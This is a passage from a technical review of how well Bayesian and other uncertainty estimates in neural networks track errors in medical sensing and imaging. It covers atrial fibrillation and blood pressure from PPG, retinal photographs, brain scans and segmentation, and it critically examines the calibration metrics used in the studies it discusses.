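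For the swapped network, the intervals for walkers are the same, but those for sitters extend 57 mmHg each way. The guarantee still holds. When the variance is bad, conformal prediction produces intervals that are too wide for some patients and too narrow for others, so the intervals are useful only if the variance ranks patients well. A clinic could calibrate sitters and walkers separately to get 95% coverage in each group, but it would need enough patients in each, and dividing patients into groups cannot guarantee coverage for an individual patient.

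For diagnoses, the method produces a set of possible classes instead of an interval. Harris and colleagues warn that the simplest score, one minus the probability of the true class, tends to give hard cases too little coverage and easy cases too much. With only two classes, the set is also hard to interpret because it often contains both. As an alternative, they describe Venn-Abers prediction, which fits isotonic regression twice, once assuming the new patient has the disease and once assuming they don't, and gives the two resulting probabilities as a range.

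### Changing the training instead

All these methods leave the network unchanged. In *Calibrated Bayesian Deep Learning for Explainable Decision Support Systems*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) instead change the training so that the network is confident when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. They published the paper in February and later revised it as *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*.

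Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction over 80 passes. With three or more classes, the same confidence can go with different entropies. Probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% have an entropy of 0.67 (using natural logarithms), while 60%, 20% and 20% have 0.95. In the first case the network has ruled out one diagnosis, and in the second it has ruled out nothing. The new loss uses these two extremes as targets:

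| Prediction | Confidence | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Above 90% | Lowest possible entropy for that confidence |
| Right | 90% or below | Confidence of 90% |
| Wrong | Above 90% | Confidence of 90% |
| Wrong | 90% or below | Highest possible entropy for that confidence |

The computer rescales each prediction's distance from its target to a number d between 0 and 1, and adds up the penalties:

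L = Σ −log(1 − d)

The penalty is 0.69 when d is 0.5 and 2.3 when d is 0.9, so the worst cases count most. Training minimises the usual negative evidence lower bound plus the sum of these penalties multiplied by a weight β.

The penalty alone does not reward calibration. A network that gave every patient exactly 90% confidence, and split the remaining 10% evenly among the other classes, would incur no penalty, however often it was wrong. Only the ordinary likelihood term prevents this, so the result depends on β, which was 0.1 for one task and 1.2 for another.

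Xu and colleagues tested the loss on chest X-rays (pneumonia, COVID-19 or neither), photographs of the retina (five grades of diabetic eye disease) and images of skin lesions (seven types). They report AvU, the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain.

| Task | Test images | Accuracy, without → with the new loss | AvU, without → with the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
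| Chest X-rays | 8,483 | 95% → 97% | 0.43 → 0.90 |
| Retina, all training data | 367 | 80% → 81% | 0.68 → 0.76 |
| Retina, a quarter of the data | 367 | 70% → 76% | 0.68 → 0.76 |
| Skin lesions | 754 | 81% → 85% | 0.79 → 0.84 |

AvU is a weak test of the improvement, even though the improvement looks consistent. A network that called every prediction certain would have an AvU equal to its accuracy. Given the accuracies in the table, its AvU would match the new loss's for the retina network trained on a quarter of the data and exceed it in the other three rows. On the X-rays, the original network was right 95% of the time but had an AvU of 0.43, so at least 52% of its predictions were right but marked uncertain. The new loss therefore mostly reduced excessive caution on the X-rays rather than overconfidence.

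The retina results can also be read less favorably. With all the training data, the original network's mean entropy was 0.34 for right predictions and 0.85 for wrong ones. With the new loss, these fell to 0.19 and 0.65, so the ratio between them grew but the difference shrank from 0.51 to 0.46. When the researchers trained on only a quarter of the data, entropy for right predictions rose to 0.56 in the original network but only to 0.26 with the new loss. Xu and colleagues count this stability as a strength, but predictions from a network trained on a quarter as many patients ought to be less certain, and a doctor would want the entropy to reflect that.

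After training, they apply dual temperature scaling, which uses one temperature for confident predictions and another for the rest. For the X-rays these were 0.874 and 2.991. The second would turn a prediction of 60%, 30% and 10% into 43%, 34% and 23%. Ordinary temperature scaling fits T to the true diagnoses, but this version picks the temperatures that bring the entropies closest to the target curve, without using the true diagnoses, so it is not surprising that calibration sometimes got worse. On the X-rays, ECE rose from 0.56% to 1.00%. On the skin lesions, ECE fell from 9.3% to 7.5%, but UCE rose from 6.1% to 9.6%.

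The second step also averages the scores over the passes before converting them to probabilities, which hides some of the disagreement between passes. If half the passes give a 25% chance of disease and half give 95%, the average probability is 60%, but converting the average score gives 72%.

The healthy X-rays came from one public collection, the pneumonia X-rays from two others, and the COVID-19 X-rays from a further set. A network can partly learn to recognise the collection instead of the disease, so the 97% accuracy and the network's confidence may not carry over to a hospital where all the images come from the same machines. Xu and colleagues also used only one random seed, so some of the smaller differences, such as the one-point gain in accuracy on 367 retinal images, could be due to chance.

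## Do the variances track errors in physiological sensing?

On PPG recordings similar to the training data, a network's predicted uncertainty is usually close to its typical error. In the main tests, predicted standard deviations for blood pressure differed from actual errors by 3% to 14% on average, and confidence about atrial fibrillation differed from accuracy by 3 to 12 percentage points. But the atrial fibrillation results come from only 24 people, and the blood pressure uncertainties can look well calibrated even when the estimates are only slightly better than guessing.

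Most of this evidence comes from two studies published in 2025 that share several authors. Bench and colleagues varied the settings of Monte Carlo dropout and IVON. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* compares eight techniques, including dropout, deep ensembles and several forms of recalibration. Both studies' calibration figures are for total uncertainty, which includes noise, not just the between-pass variance.

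### Atrial fibrillation: more randomness, better calibration

Both studies used DeepBeat, a collection of 25-second recordings, mostly from a wrist-worn device. The wearers included people about to have cardioversion (a treatment that restores a normal heart rhythm), people taking exercise tests and people going about their daily lives. Bench and colleagues trained a small network on recordings from 88 people and tested it on recordings from 24 others, using 100 passes per recording. With IVON, they also drew 60 sets of weights for every batch of training data, which makes training much slower.

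The table shows their results. The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random recording with atrial fibrillation above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method and setting | AUC | ECE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout rate 5% | 0.84 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| Dropout rate 10% | 0.85 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| Dropout rate 40% | 0.85 | 0.036 | 0.096 |
| IVON, initial Hessian 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.074 | 0.044 |
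| IVON, initial Hessian 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.073 | 0.040 |
| IVON, initial Hessian 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.026 | 0.106 |

Raising the dropout rate from 5% to 40% reduced ECE from 0.064 to 0.036. IVON had its lowest ECE, 0.026, with the smallest initial Hessian, which spreads the weights most widely. The extra randomness probably helped because the networks were overconfident to begin with. When the passes differ more, their average is a less extreme probability. For example, passes of 99%, 95% and 55% average 83%. The AUC hardly changed, so the randomness improved the calibration without making the network much better at recognising atrial fibrillation.

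UCE moved in the opposite direction, rising from 0.053 to 0.096 with dropout. Bench and colleagues concluded that the best setting depends on whether one expresses uncertainty as a probability or an entropy. But the rise in UCE probably reflects the mismatch between entropy and error rate described earlier, rather than worse calibration. If a perfectly calibrated network's confidence were spread evenly from 50% to 100%, its UCE would be 0.11. The two settings with the lowest ECE have UCEs close to that, 0.096 and 0.106. *A systematic evaluation* also attributes the disagreement between UCE and the other measures to this mismatch.

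IVON was less accurate than dropout at every setting. With the cutoff set so that the network correctly classified 80% of the recordings without atrial fibrillation, it detected 70% to 75% of the recordings with atrial fibrillation using dropout, and 55% to 62% using IVON. The IVON setting with the best calibration here reduced accuracy to chance on CIFAR-10, so a good setting for one task can be useless for another.

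Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because the five test patients without atrial fibrillation contributed an average of 12% of the recordings each. If the network's accuracy for one of them were 20 points higher, its overall accuracy would rise by about 2.5 points, which is nearly as large as the difference in ECE between dropout rates of 5% and 40%. All the settings were tested on the same 24 people, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer, but they might rank differently on another 24.

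Another problem is that the most certain predictions were mostly "no atrial fibrillation", possibly because a regular pulse is easy to recognise, while an irregular one could come from atrial fibrillation or wrist movement. Bench and colleagues warn that relying only on very confident predictions would lead to many false negatives. A watch that reported only its most certain results would mostly reassure people and seldom detect the condition. If it instead referred people with uncertain results for an ECG, many cases could still be found, though not those where the watch was confident and wrong.

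### Recalibration and missed cases

On DeepBeat, *A systematic evaluation* tested two larger designs, a version of the image network AlexNet and a deeper residual network (ResNet). Dropout used 50 passes, and the deep ensemble had five members. The recalibration methods learned their corrections from the data of 34 people who were in neither the training set nor the test set.

| Method | ECE, AlexNet | ECE, ResNet | AUC, AlexNet | AUC, ResNet |
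|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.076 | 0.074 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Dropout with temperature scaling | 0.068 | 0.078 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Dropout with isotonic regression | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Ensemble with isotonic regression | 0.062 | 0.050 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Venn-Abers prediction | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

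Dropout was better calibrated than a single network, by a wide margin with AlexNet and a narrow one with ResNet. An ensemble of five networks did about as well as dropout, and isotonic regression further improved the calibration of both. Venn-Abers prediction was just as well calibrated, and its AUCs match those of the single network, which suggests that it used no weight sampling. Recalibrating a single network may therefore be enough if the only aim is a trustworthy probability.

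The results look much worse when recordings with and without atrial fibrillation are assessed separately. For AlexNet with dropout and isotonic regression, ECE was 0.048 overall, but 0.229 for recordings without atrial fibrillation and 0.338 for those with it. *A systematic evaluation* concludes that the techniques favour overall reliability at the expense of reliability within the individual classes.

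That conclusion is probably too harsh, because the gaps come partly from grouping the cases by true diagnosis. The network correctly classified 95% of the recordings without atrial fibrillation and 36% of those with it. If it was underconfident throughout the first group and overconfident throughout the second, the ECE figures imply an average confidence of about 72% in the first and 70% in the second, close to its overall accuracy of 73%.

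The accuracies for the two groups let us calculate how often each predicted diagnosis was right:

| AlexNet with dropout | Before isotonic regression | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings with atrial fibrillation that the network detected | 54% | 36% |
| "Atrial fibrillation" predictions that were right | 70% | 81% |
| "No atrial fibrillation" predictions that were wrong | 24% | 29% |

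Recalibration lowered many probabilities from above 50% to below it, so positive predictions became more trustworthy but the network missed more cases. The AUC was still 0.82, so a clinic could detect more cases by lowering the cutoff, though it would also get more false alarms. A clinic that looked only at the fall in ECE from 0.071 to 0.048 would not know to do this.

These probabilities are also accurate only for a group in which about 38% of recordings show atrial fibrillation. The condition is much rarer among ordinary smartwatch users, so the same positive prediction would be wrong more often.

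An earlier project, BayesBeat, used Bayes by Backprop to detect atrial fibrillation from PPG signals and estimate the uncertainty of each result. Bench and colleagues consider this kind of training harder to scale to large networks and data sets, so they tested dropout and IVON instead.

### Blood pressure in patients the network already knows

For blood pressure, both studies used VitalDB, a collection of recordings from surgical patients at Seoul National University Hospital. Each ten-second PPG recording is paired with a blood pressure reading taken inside an artery. The patients' average systolic pressure was 115 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 19 mmHg.

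Bench and colleagues trained a residual network on about 419,000 recordings from 1,293 patients. They tested it on about 52,000 other recordings from the same patients, using 50 passes for each. This test resembles using a device that already has some cuff readings from its owner, which is easier than estimating a stranger's blood pressure.

The average absolute error for systolic pressure was 9.5 mmHg with a dropout rate of 1%, 8.6 with 5% and 11.2 with 40%. Even at the best rate, 45% of the systolic estimates received the lowest of four grades in an IEEE standard for cuffless devices. Uncertainty also seemed to match error better at the two lower rates. But the highest rate gave the best ECE for atrial fibrillation, so one cannot recommend a single dropout rate for PPG signals in general.

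Higher dropout rates also increased the share of the total variance that came from differences between passes. The training data were the same at every rate, so this share cannot simply measure how much data the network lacks. The high correlations between the two parts of the variance also suggest this. The correlation was highest, at 0.81, at the most accurate dropout rate, 5%, so choosing the best rate for accuracy did not separate the two parts.

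Bench and colleagues also plotted the error of each prediction against its uncertainty. Predictions with the same uncertainty had very different errors, and many errors were smaller than the uncertainty. They took this as a sign that the uncertainties were poor for individual predictions and probably too large.

But a perfectly calibrated network would produce a similar plot. If it predicts a standard deviation of 10 mmHg for a large group of recordings and the errors are Gaussian, a third of the errors will be smaller than 4.3 mmHg and a tenth will be larger than 16.4 mmHg. About 68% will be smaller than 10 mmHg, which can make the predicted standard deviation look too large. A wide scatter is therefore not evidence that the variances are wrong, and ENCE is a better test.

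*A systematic evaluation* reports ENCE for the same task and adds a harder version in which none of the 144 test patients appear in the training data. The table gives the results for systolic pressure with ResNet.

| Method | Error, known patients (mmHg) | ENCE, known patients | Error, new patients (mmHg) | ENCE, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the training median | 14.9 | – | 14.9 | – |
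| Single network | 9.3 | 0.133 | 12.4 | 0.109 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.4 | 0.062 | 12.5 | 0.058 |
| Deep ensemble | 8.6 | 0.103 | 12.3 | 0.041 |
| Ensemble with temperature scaling | 8.6 | 0.082 | 12.3 | 0.107 |
| Ensemble with isotonic regression | 8.6 | 0.084 | 12.3 | 0.106 |

For known patients, dropout had both the smallest error and the lowest ENCE of these methods. With AlexNet, however, the ensemble's ENCE was 0.025 and dropout's was 0.085, although both had the same error of about 10.3 mmHg. The choice of network can therefore matter as much as the choice of uncertainty method.

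The predicted standard deviations were slightly too small for the single ResNet, where 66% of true pressures fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with a target of 68%. They were too large for dropout (74%) and the ensemble (76%). Averaging several networks reduces the error, but the noise variance in the total predictive variance still reflects the larger errors of the individual networks.

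### New patients: good calibration, poor estimates

For new patients, the average error was about 12.4 mmHg, only 17% better than always predicting the median. For known patients, dropout was 44% better than predicting the median. Much of the apparent skill on known patients must therefore come from training on data from the same people.

Yet the uncertainties were better calibrated for new patients than for known ones. The ensemble's ENCE was 0.041 for new patients and 0.103 for known ones, and even a single AlexNet had an ENCE of 0.046 for new patients. But a low ENCE does not mean that the uncertainties vary between patients. Always predicting the median, with a constant standard deviation of about 19 mmHg, would also give an ENCE close to zero.

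If the errors are roughly Gaussian, an average error of 12.4 mmHg corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15.5 mmHg, close to the wider of the two in the opening example of a 138 mmHg reading. A doctor relying on a calibrated variance would correctly decide to use a cuff, but would do so for most patients. No uncertainty method can fix this, because the problem is the accuracy of the estimates.

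Recalibration improved calibration for known patients but often worsened it for new ones. Temperature scaling raised the ensemble's ENCE from 0.041 to 0.107, and isotonic regression had almost the same effect. Conformal prediction did more damage, raising the single ResNet's ENCE from 0.109 to 0.231. The share of true pressures that fell within the ResNet's 68% intervals also dropped, from 65% to 59%. *A systematic evaluation* did not apply these corrections to dropout in the blood pressure tests, so it does not show whether they would have worsened dropout's calibration too.

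Temperature scaling seems to have worsened the ensemble's calibration mainly by making its standard deviations too small. The share of true pressures within one standard deviation fell from 68% to 63% after scaling, which is what happens with Gaussian errors when every standard deviation is about 9% too small. That alone would produce an ENCE of about 0.10, so it accounts for nearly all the loss of calibration.

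A mistake of 9% is not surprising, because the 16,200 recordings in the calibration set came from only 45 patients. If each patient's errors were all equally large, the recordings would provide only 45 independent measurements of error size, and the scaling factor would have a standard error of roughly 10%. The actual standard error is probably smaller, since errors also vary within a patient. These 45 patients may by chance have been easier to predict than the 144 in the test set.

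Most of the recalibration methods failed in the same direction, but they all used the same 45 patients, so these failures are not independent evidence against each method. *A systematic evaluation* suggests that the two groups of patients may have been too different and draws no firm conclusion about which method is best. A useful next step would be to repeat the recalibration with many random choices of patients. If the intervals were too wide about as often as too narrow, the calibration set would need more patients, and more recordings from the same patients would help very little.

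The new patients came from the same hospital as the training patients, so even this test is easier than one using blood pressure data from another hospital or device.

### Skin measurements: 500 draws but no variance

Some researchers draw many sets of weights without using the variance. *Robust estimation of skin physiological parameters from hyperspectral images* (Manojlović, Tomanič and colleagues, 2025) estimates seven properties of the skin, including melanin, bilirubin, and haemoglobin with and without oxygen. A hyperspectral camera records how much light the skin reflects at each of hundreds of wavelengths. Estimating the properties from this spectrum is difficult because different combinations of them can produce almost the same spectrum.

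They trained a Bayesian network with one hidden layer on 35,000 simulated spectra, using variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight. For each new spectrum, they drew 500 sets of weights, each of which produced a candidate answer. A second network converted every candidate back into a spectrum, and they kept the candidate whose spectrum best matched the camera's measurement.

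Manojlović and colleagues tested the method on images of the forearms of 21 healthy volunteers. The average difference between the fitted and measured spectra was 0.0141, compared with 0.0226 for an ordinary network with the same input and 0.0149 for a standard physical fitting method. The Bayesian method took about 1 millisecond per spectrum and the physical one 360. They also inflated a cuff around another volunteer's upper arm for about three minutes, and the method detected the change in blood oxygen.

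These results concern accuracy, and the study did not compare the spread of the 500 answers with their errors. The simulated data show why that comparison would be valuable. On clean simulated spectra, where the true skin properties are known, choosing the best match reduced the error in the spectrum from 0.0086 to 0.0077 but roughly doubled the error in all seven properties. A candidate can therefore match the spectrum well and still be wrong about the skin. If many different candidates match almost equally well, a doctor could tell from their spread, but not from the best match alone, that the answer may be wrong.

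The quality of the match may still be useful as a different kind of warning, because it was poor over blood vessels, which the simulated skin did not represent well. Manojlović and colleagues suggest that diseased skin might also match poorly, but all their volunteers were healthy and had fairly light skin.

### Heart, brain and muscle signals

Few studies of other signals seem to test calibration. de Jong and colleagues reviewed 53 papers from before 2024, mostly on ECG, EEG (electrical recordings of the brain) and EMG (electrical recordings of muscles). Of these, 20 used Monte Carlo dropout, eight used ensembles, six used variational inference and two used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, another name for Neal's hybrid method. Eighteen papers used the uncertainty to reject difficult cases. They cite only three for using ECE to check whether the probabilities were right, though others may have tested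 calibration another way.

Among the studies that did examine calibration, Song and colleagues estimated heart rate from remote PPG, which measures the pulse without touching the skin. Bench and colleagues report that Song's team compared dropout with deep ensembles, recalibrated both and plotted stated uncertainty against observed error. Both methods gave accurate uncertainties, though the ensemble did somewhat better, and most of the total uncertainty was aleatoric. Song's team did not explain their choice of dropout rate, and a better rate might have reduced the need for recalibration.

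Two smaller blood pressure studies offer weaker support. Han and colleagues used dropout with features from remote PPG and found that the uncertainty rose with the error. This is evidence that the uncertainties rank predictions by error, but they could still be far too large or too small. Asgharnezhad and colleagues classified pressure as normal, slightly raised or high, and tuned the dropout rate with an automatic search. They reported good calibration based on how often wrong predictions were uncertain and correct ones certain. This measure is much like AvU and has the same weakness.

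Many other studies show only that discarding uncertain cases raises accuracy. One is the ECG study mentioned earlier, which compared dropout, variational inference and several kinds of ensemble across eight diagnoses. Methods that modelled both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty were more accurate than those that modelled only epistemic uncertainty. The researchers suggested that modelling the noise was more useful because the large training set left little epistemic uncertainty.

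Such results are hard to compare unless every method discards the same share of cases. In one study of epileptic activity in sleep EEG, a network that averaged over a Gaussian distribution of weights was up to 1 percentage point more accurate than an ordinary network, but it also rejected up to 15 percentage points more of the recordings. The ordinary network might have gained as much accuracy by rejecting as many recordings. De Jong and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the share of cases kept at every possible rejection threshold.

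Even the best possible uncertainty estimate would not perfectly separate right predictions from wrong ones. In a heart attack study that added noise to ECGs, the network sometimes guessed the right diagnosis from a recording too noisy to read. High uncertainty was correct in those cases, but it would count as a mistake in a test in which every uncertain prediction should be wrong.

Two studies with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo give early evidence on whether sampling closer to the true posterior helps small biosignal networks. Chetkin and colleagues classified imagined movements from EEG. Their method did better than an ensemble with one network design, but the difference was not statistically significant with another. Zhang and colleagues estimated the turning force at the knee from EMG, and their predictions and uncertainties were comparable to those of a Gaussian process, a statistical method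 that needs no neural network. Neither study shows a clear gain in calibration from more thorough sampling.

The most direct test of the between-pass variance is a comparison on sleep EEG. The researchers used dropout and rejected uncertain cases either by the variance of the class probability across passes or by its mean. Rejecting by the mean improved accuracy more across several data sets. For example, suppose every pass gives one recording a 55% probability of deep sleep, while for another recording half the passes give 80% and half give 100%. A calibrated network would be wrong about the first recording 45% of the time and about the second only 10% of the time, but the between-pass variance is zero for the first and 0.01 for the second. Rejecting by variance would therefore discard the second recording and keep the first.

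Milanés-Hermosilla and colleagues found something similar in a study of imagined movements. They used dropout and compared how well four measures of uncertainty separated right predictions from wrong ones. The best measure was the average gap between the probabilities of the predicted class and the next most likely class, ahead of between-pass variance and mutual information. De Jong and colleagues caution that other researchers need to repeat this with different networks and data.

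The mean probability works well partly because it already includes some of the disagreement between passes. But an ordinary network also provides a class probability, from a single pass, and De Jong and colleagues note that these probabilities are often fairly good measures of uncertainty. They recommend that every study of a Bayesian network include an ordinary one for comparison. In the atrial fibrillation tests, which include this comparison, 50 dropout passes reduced ECE from 0.098 to 0.087 with ResNet, and from 0.122 to 0.071 with AlexNet.

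## Do they track errors in medical images and patient records?

In most studies of medical images and patient records, uncertainty from sampled weights tends to be higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. Referring the most uncertain cases to a doctor therefore makes the remaining predictions more accurate. But an ordinary network's softmax confidence, the probability it gives its chosen diagnosis in a single pass, can often work about as well for choosing which cases to refer. Few studies compare the variance between passes with this simpler signal, and their results are mixed. Sampling looks more useful for outlining organs and tumours, because each pass produces a complete outline to compare with the others.

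### Referring the most uncertain retinal photographs

In an early large test, *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), Leibig, Allken and colleagues trained networks to recognise diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. A public competition supplied 35,126 photographs for training and 53,576 for testing, each with a clinician's grade from 0 (healthy) to 4. The networks used Monte Carlo dropout with a rate of 20%. The researchers took the average probability of disease across passes as the prediction and the standard deviation as the uncertainty.

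Leibig and colleagues then sorted the test photographs by uncertainty and set aside the most uncertain, as if referring them to a specialist. When they referred 20%, accuracy on the rest was about 90%, compared with about 87% when they referred the same number at random.

These figures imply that the referred fifth contained nearly 40% of all the errors. About one in four referred predictions was wrong, compared with one in ten of the rest. Referring cases by the spread between passes therefore caught errors much better than chance, but still missed most of them.

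For detecting mild or worse disease, the AUC also rose from 0.889 with no referrals to 0.918 with 30% referred. For moderate or worse disease, it rose from 0.927 to 0.956.

Some of the referrals also made medical sense. With a cutoff of 0.2 on the standard deviation, nearly 20% of the referred photographs came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of the rest. A doctor would want to examine such patients again, because it is unclear whether to count them as diseased. The network classified each photograph without using the one of the other eye.

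To see whether sampling was necessary, Leibig and colleagues turned off dropout and ranked the photographs by the entropy of the single prediction. The AUC improved less than it did with dropout. For mild disease, referring up to about 30% of the photographs in this way gave a lower AUC than referring them at random.

The AUC can be misleading here, though, because referral changes which patients remain. In a made-up example, a network sees 300 diseased and 700 healthy eyes:

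| Probability of disease | Diseased eyes | Healthy eyes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90 | 0 |
| 55% | 150 | 70 |
| 5% | 60 | 630 |

With a cutoff of 50%, the network classifies 87% of the eyes correctly. Referring the 220 eyes at 55% raises its accuracy on the rest to 92% but lowers the AUC from 0.87 to 0.80. The AUC falls because the 60 diseased eyes that the network confidently missed become a larger share of the remaining diseased eyes. A falling AUC therefore doesn't prove that an ordinary network refers the wrong cases. This effect may not explain the whole difference between the ordinary network and dropout, since it also applied to referral with dropout, which still raised the AUC.

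Leibig and colleagues also found that the entropy of the average probability worked about as well as the standard deviation across passes. The benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging many passes, and a doctor would have lost little by ignoring how much the predictions varied.

### How good is an ordinary network's confidence?

A broader comparison gives less reason to sample weights. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine ways of scoring confidence on six medical image datasets. These included microscope images, CT slices, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, and retinal photographs from the competition that Leibig and colleagues used. The scores included softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout, a Laplace approximation, and small deep ensembles.

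None of the other methods consistently beat softmax confidence at separating right predictions from wrong ones. Bernhardt and colleagues got the same result with two other network designs, though they left out three of the methods that need more computation. But on most of the collections, a softmax confidence cutoff that flagged 20% of the right predictions still missed a large share of the errors.

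The comparison was fair in two ways that many others are not. All the networks trained with dropout, including those that made ordinary predictions, so any difference came from using dropout at prediction time. The main measure was the AUC for separating right predictions from wrong ones, which doesn't directly reward accuracy. Because the ensembles were more accurate than single networks on all six collections, they would have looked better on a plot of accuracy against the share of cases kept, even if their confidence was no better at finding errors.

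Better calibration does not necessarily help to find errors, because it can change the confidence values without changing how they rank the cases. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that made the same predictions and ranked the cases in the same order of confidence. One had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02, and the other, whose confidence was always at least 90%, had an ECE of 0.45. Both had an AUC of 0.82 for separating correct predictions from incorrect ones.

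This benchmark doesn't rule out an advantage for the between-pass variance. Bernhardt and colleagues scored dropout by the average probability over ten passes or the entropy of that average, not the variance. They also used a dropout rate of 10%, half that of Leibig and colleagues. But the other evidence gives little reason to expect the variance to do better, since it performed about as well as the entropy of the average on retinal photographs and worse than the average probability on sleep EEG.

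### Small studies of brain and lung scans

Several newer studies report large gains from uncertainty estimates without showing that an ordinary network would have done worse. In *Enabling uncertainty estimation in neural networks through weight perturbation*, Ferrante, Boccato and Toschi (2024) trained an ordinary network to tell MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight in the last layer and ran each test scan through the network 100 times.

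Accuracy was 87% on all the test scans and 95% on the three quarters with the smallest spread. These percentages imply 10 errors in 76 scans. Seven of the errors were among the 19 scans rejected for having the largest spread, and three among the 57 kept. That is a good result, but the 95% interval for the accuracy on 57 scans runs from about 86% to 98%. Ferrante and colleagues also chose the threshold after seeing its effect on these scans, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

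It is also unclear what the sampling added. Before the last layer, the network summarises a scan as a list of numbers, h. Adding independent noise of size s to the weights of both outputs changes the difference between their scores by a random amount with standard deviation √2 s‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of h (the square root of the sum of its squares). For small changes, the standard deviation of the predicted probability p is therefore about

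p(1 − p) × √2 s‖h‖

The first factor comes from the ordinary prediction. If ‖h‖ is similar for all scans, the spread will rank them as softmax confidence does. Any extra information must come from differences in ‖h‖, which a single pass also provides. The noise level does not depend on the amount of training data, so the spread is better understood as a test of sensitivity than as a sample from a posterior.

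The evidence from lung scans is even more limited. *Enhancing Diagnostic in 3D COVID-19 Pneumonia CT-scans through Explainable Uncertainty Bayesian Quantification* (Liscano Fierro and Hortúa, 2025) compared ordinary and Bayesian networks for detecting COVID-19 pneumonia. The best Bayesian network used multiplicative normalising flows, which let weights vary together instead of independently. It was about as accurate as the best ordinary network, which classified about 96% of the test scans correctly.

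They examined the uncertainty on only six scans, four of which came from grades of disease that they had left out of training:

| True condition | 95% interval for the probability of pneumonia | Bayesian prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mild pneumonia | 94% to 100% | Right |
| Mild pneumonia | 0.1% to 15% | Wrong |
| Very severe pneumonia | 47% to 99% | Right |
| Very severe pneumonia | Almost exactly 100% | Right |
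| No pneumonia | 1% to 83% | Right |
| No pneumonia | 0.1% to 4% | Right |

Two of the correct predictions had intervals three to five times wider than the interval for the wrong prediction, which Liscano Fierro and Hortúa describe as remarkably wide. A rule that referred the two most uncertain scans would therefore have missed the only error. The wide interval in the fifth row could have been a useful warning, because the ordinary network wrongly detected pneumonia in that scan. Six scans are too few to show whether uncertainty generally tracks errors.

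Liu, Zhao and Rubin (2020) used a larger training set in *Uncertainty Quantification in Chest X-Ray Image Classification using Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, but they did not test the between-pass variance. They trained five network designs on about 223,000 chest X-rays and evaluated them on 234. To sample weights, they used SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through during extra training. They concluded only that uncertainty may improve performance for some measures and findings.

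Liu and colleagues used the total variance for each finding, which depends only on the average probability. Their method could still do better than an ordinary network because it averages ten passes, but it doesn't separately use how much the passes differ.

Some evidence that the spread itself tracks errors comes from retinal scans made by optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image the layers of tissue. The review *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* describes a study by Laves and colleagues in which false positives had a larger standard deviation than true positives, both with dropout and with variational inference. Xu and colleagues' 2026 tests were larger than most of these but mainly compared two versions of a Bayesian network.

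### Good calibration for pixels, poor calibration for scans

Segmentation outlines a structure in an image by deciding whether each pixel belongs to it. A single scan therefore produces thousands or millions of predictions, and their uncertainties can look good on average even when the outline is useless.

Suppose a brain scan has 1,000,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and a tumour fills 10,000 of them. A network calls every voxel healthy with 99.9% confidence. It is right about 99% of the voxels, so its ECE on this scan is only 0.009. Yet its Dice score is zero, because it found none of the tumour.

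Pooling voxels from many patients can also hide miscalibration in individual scans, just as overall coverage hid the difference between sitters and walkers. A network that assigns 90% confidence to its labels for voxels near the edge of a tumour may be right about 99% of them in easy scans and 81% in hard ones.

*Analyzing the Quality and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Jungo, Balsiger and Reyes, 2020) reports this pattern in brain tumours. The common methods tested were usually well calibrated over the whole data set but noticeably miscalibrated for individual patients. The voxel uncertainties were of limited use for finding exactly where an outline was wrong, but combining them into one score per patient helped to identify failed segmentations.

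Dropout may also miss some of the places where errors are most common. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), dropout uncertainty can be only moderate at edges and in thin structures such as blood vessels. Test-time augmentation, which changes the input image instead of the weights, often produces strongly conflicting predictions there.

### Turning a million variances into one score

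A doctor deciding whether to check an outline needs one score for the whole scan. The simplest is the average variance or entropy over all pixels. With more than two classes, each pixel first needs a single value. *Estimating uncertainty in deep learning for reporting confidence to clinicians* (Ghoshal, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) gets this value by averaging the standard deviations of the class probabilities.

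But averaging over pixels can favour the wrong scans, because large structures have long edges and edges are nearly always somewhat uncertain. Pairwise Dice avoids much of this problem by comparing whole outlines. If A and B are the sets of pixels inside the outlines from two passes, then

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A| is the number of pixels in A and A ∩ B contains the pixels they share. The score for the scan is the average over all pairs of passes.

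The next table compares the two scores for a made-up image of 256 × 256 pixels. In the first case, every pass outlines the same 20,000 pixels of a large organ, plus a random half of the 1,000 pixels around its edge. In the second, half the passes outline a 100-pixel lesion and the other half outline nothing. Two empty outlines count as full agreement.

| Structure | Average pixel variance | Average pairwise Dice |
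|---|---|---|
| Large organ with an uncertain edge | 0.0038 | 0.99 |
| Small lesion that half the passes miss | 0.0004 | 0.50 |

The average variance is ten times higher for the organ than for the lesion, although any of the organ outlines would probably be acceptable. Pairwise Dice correctly identifies the lesion as the less reliable result, since some passes mark a lesion and others mark none.

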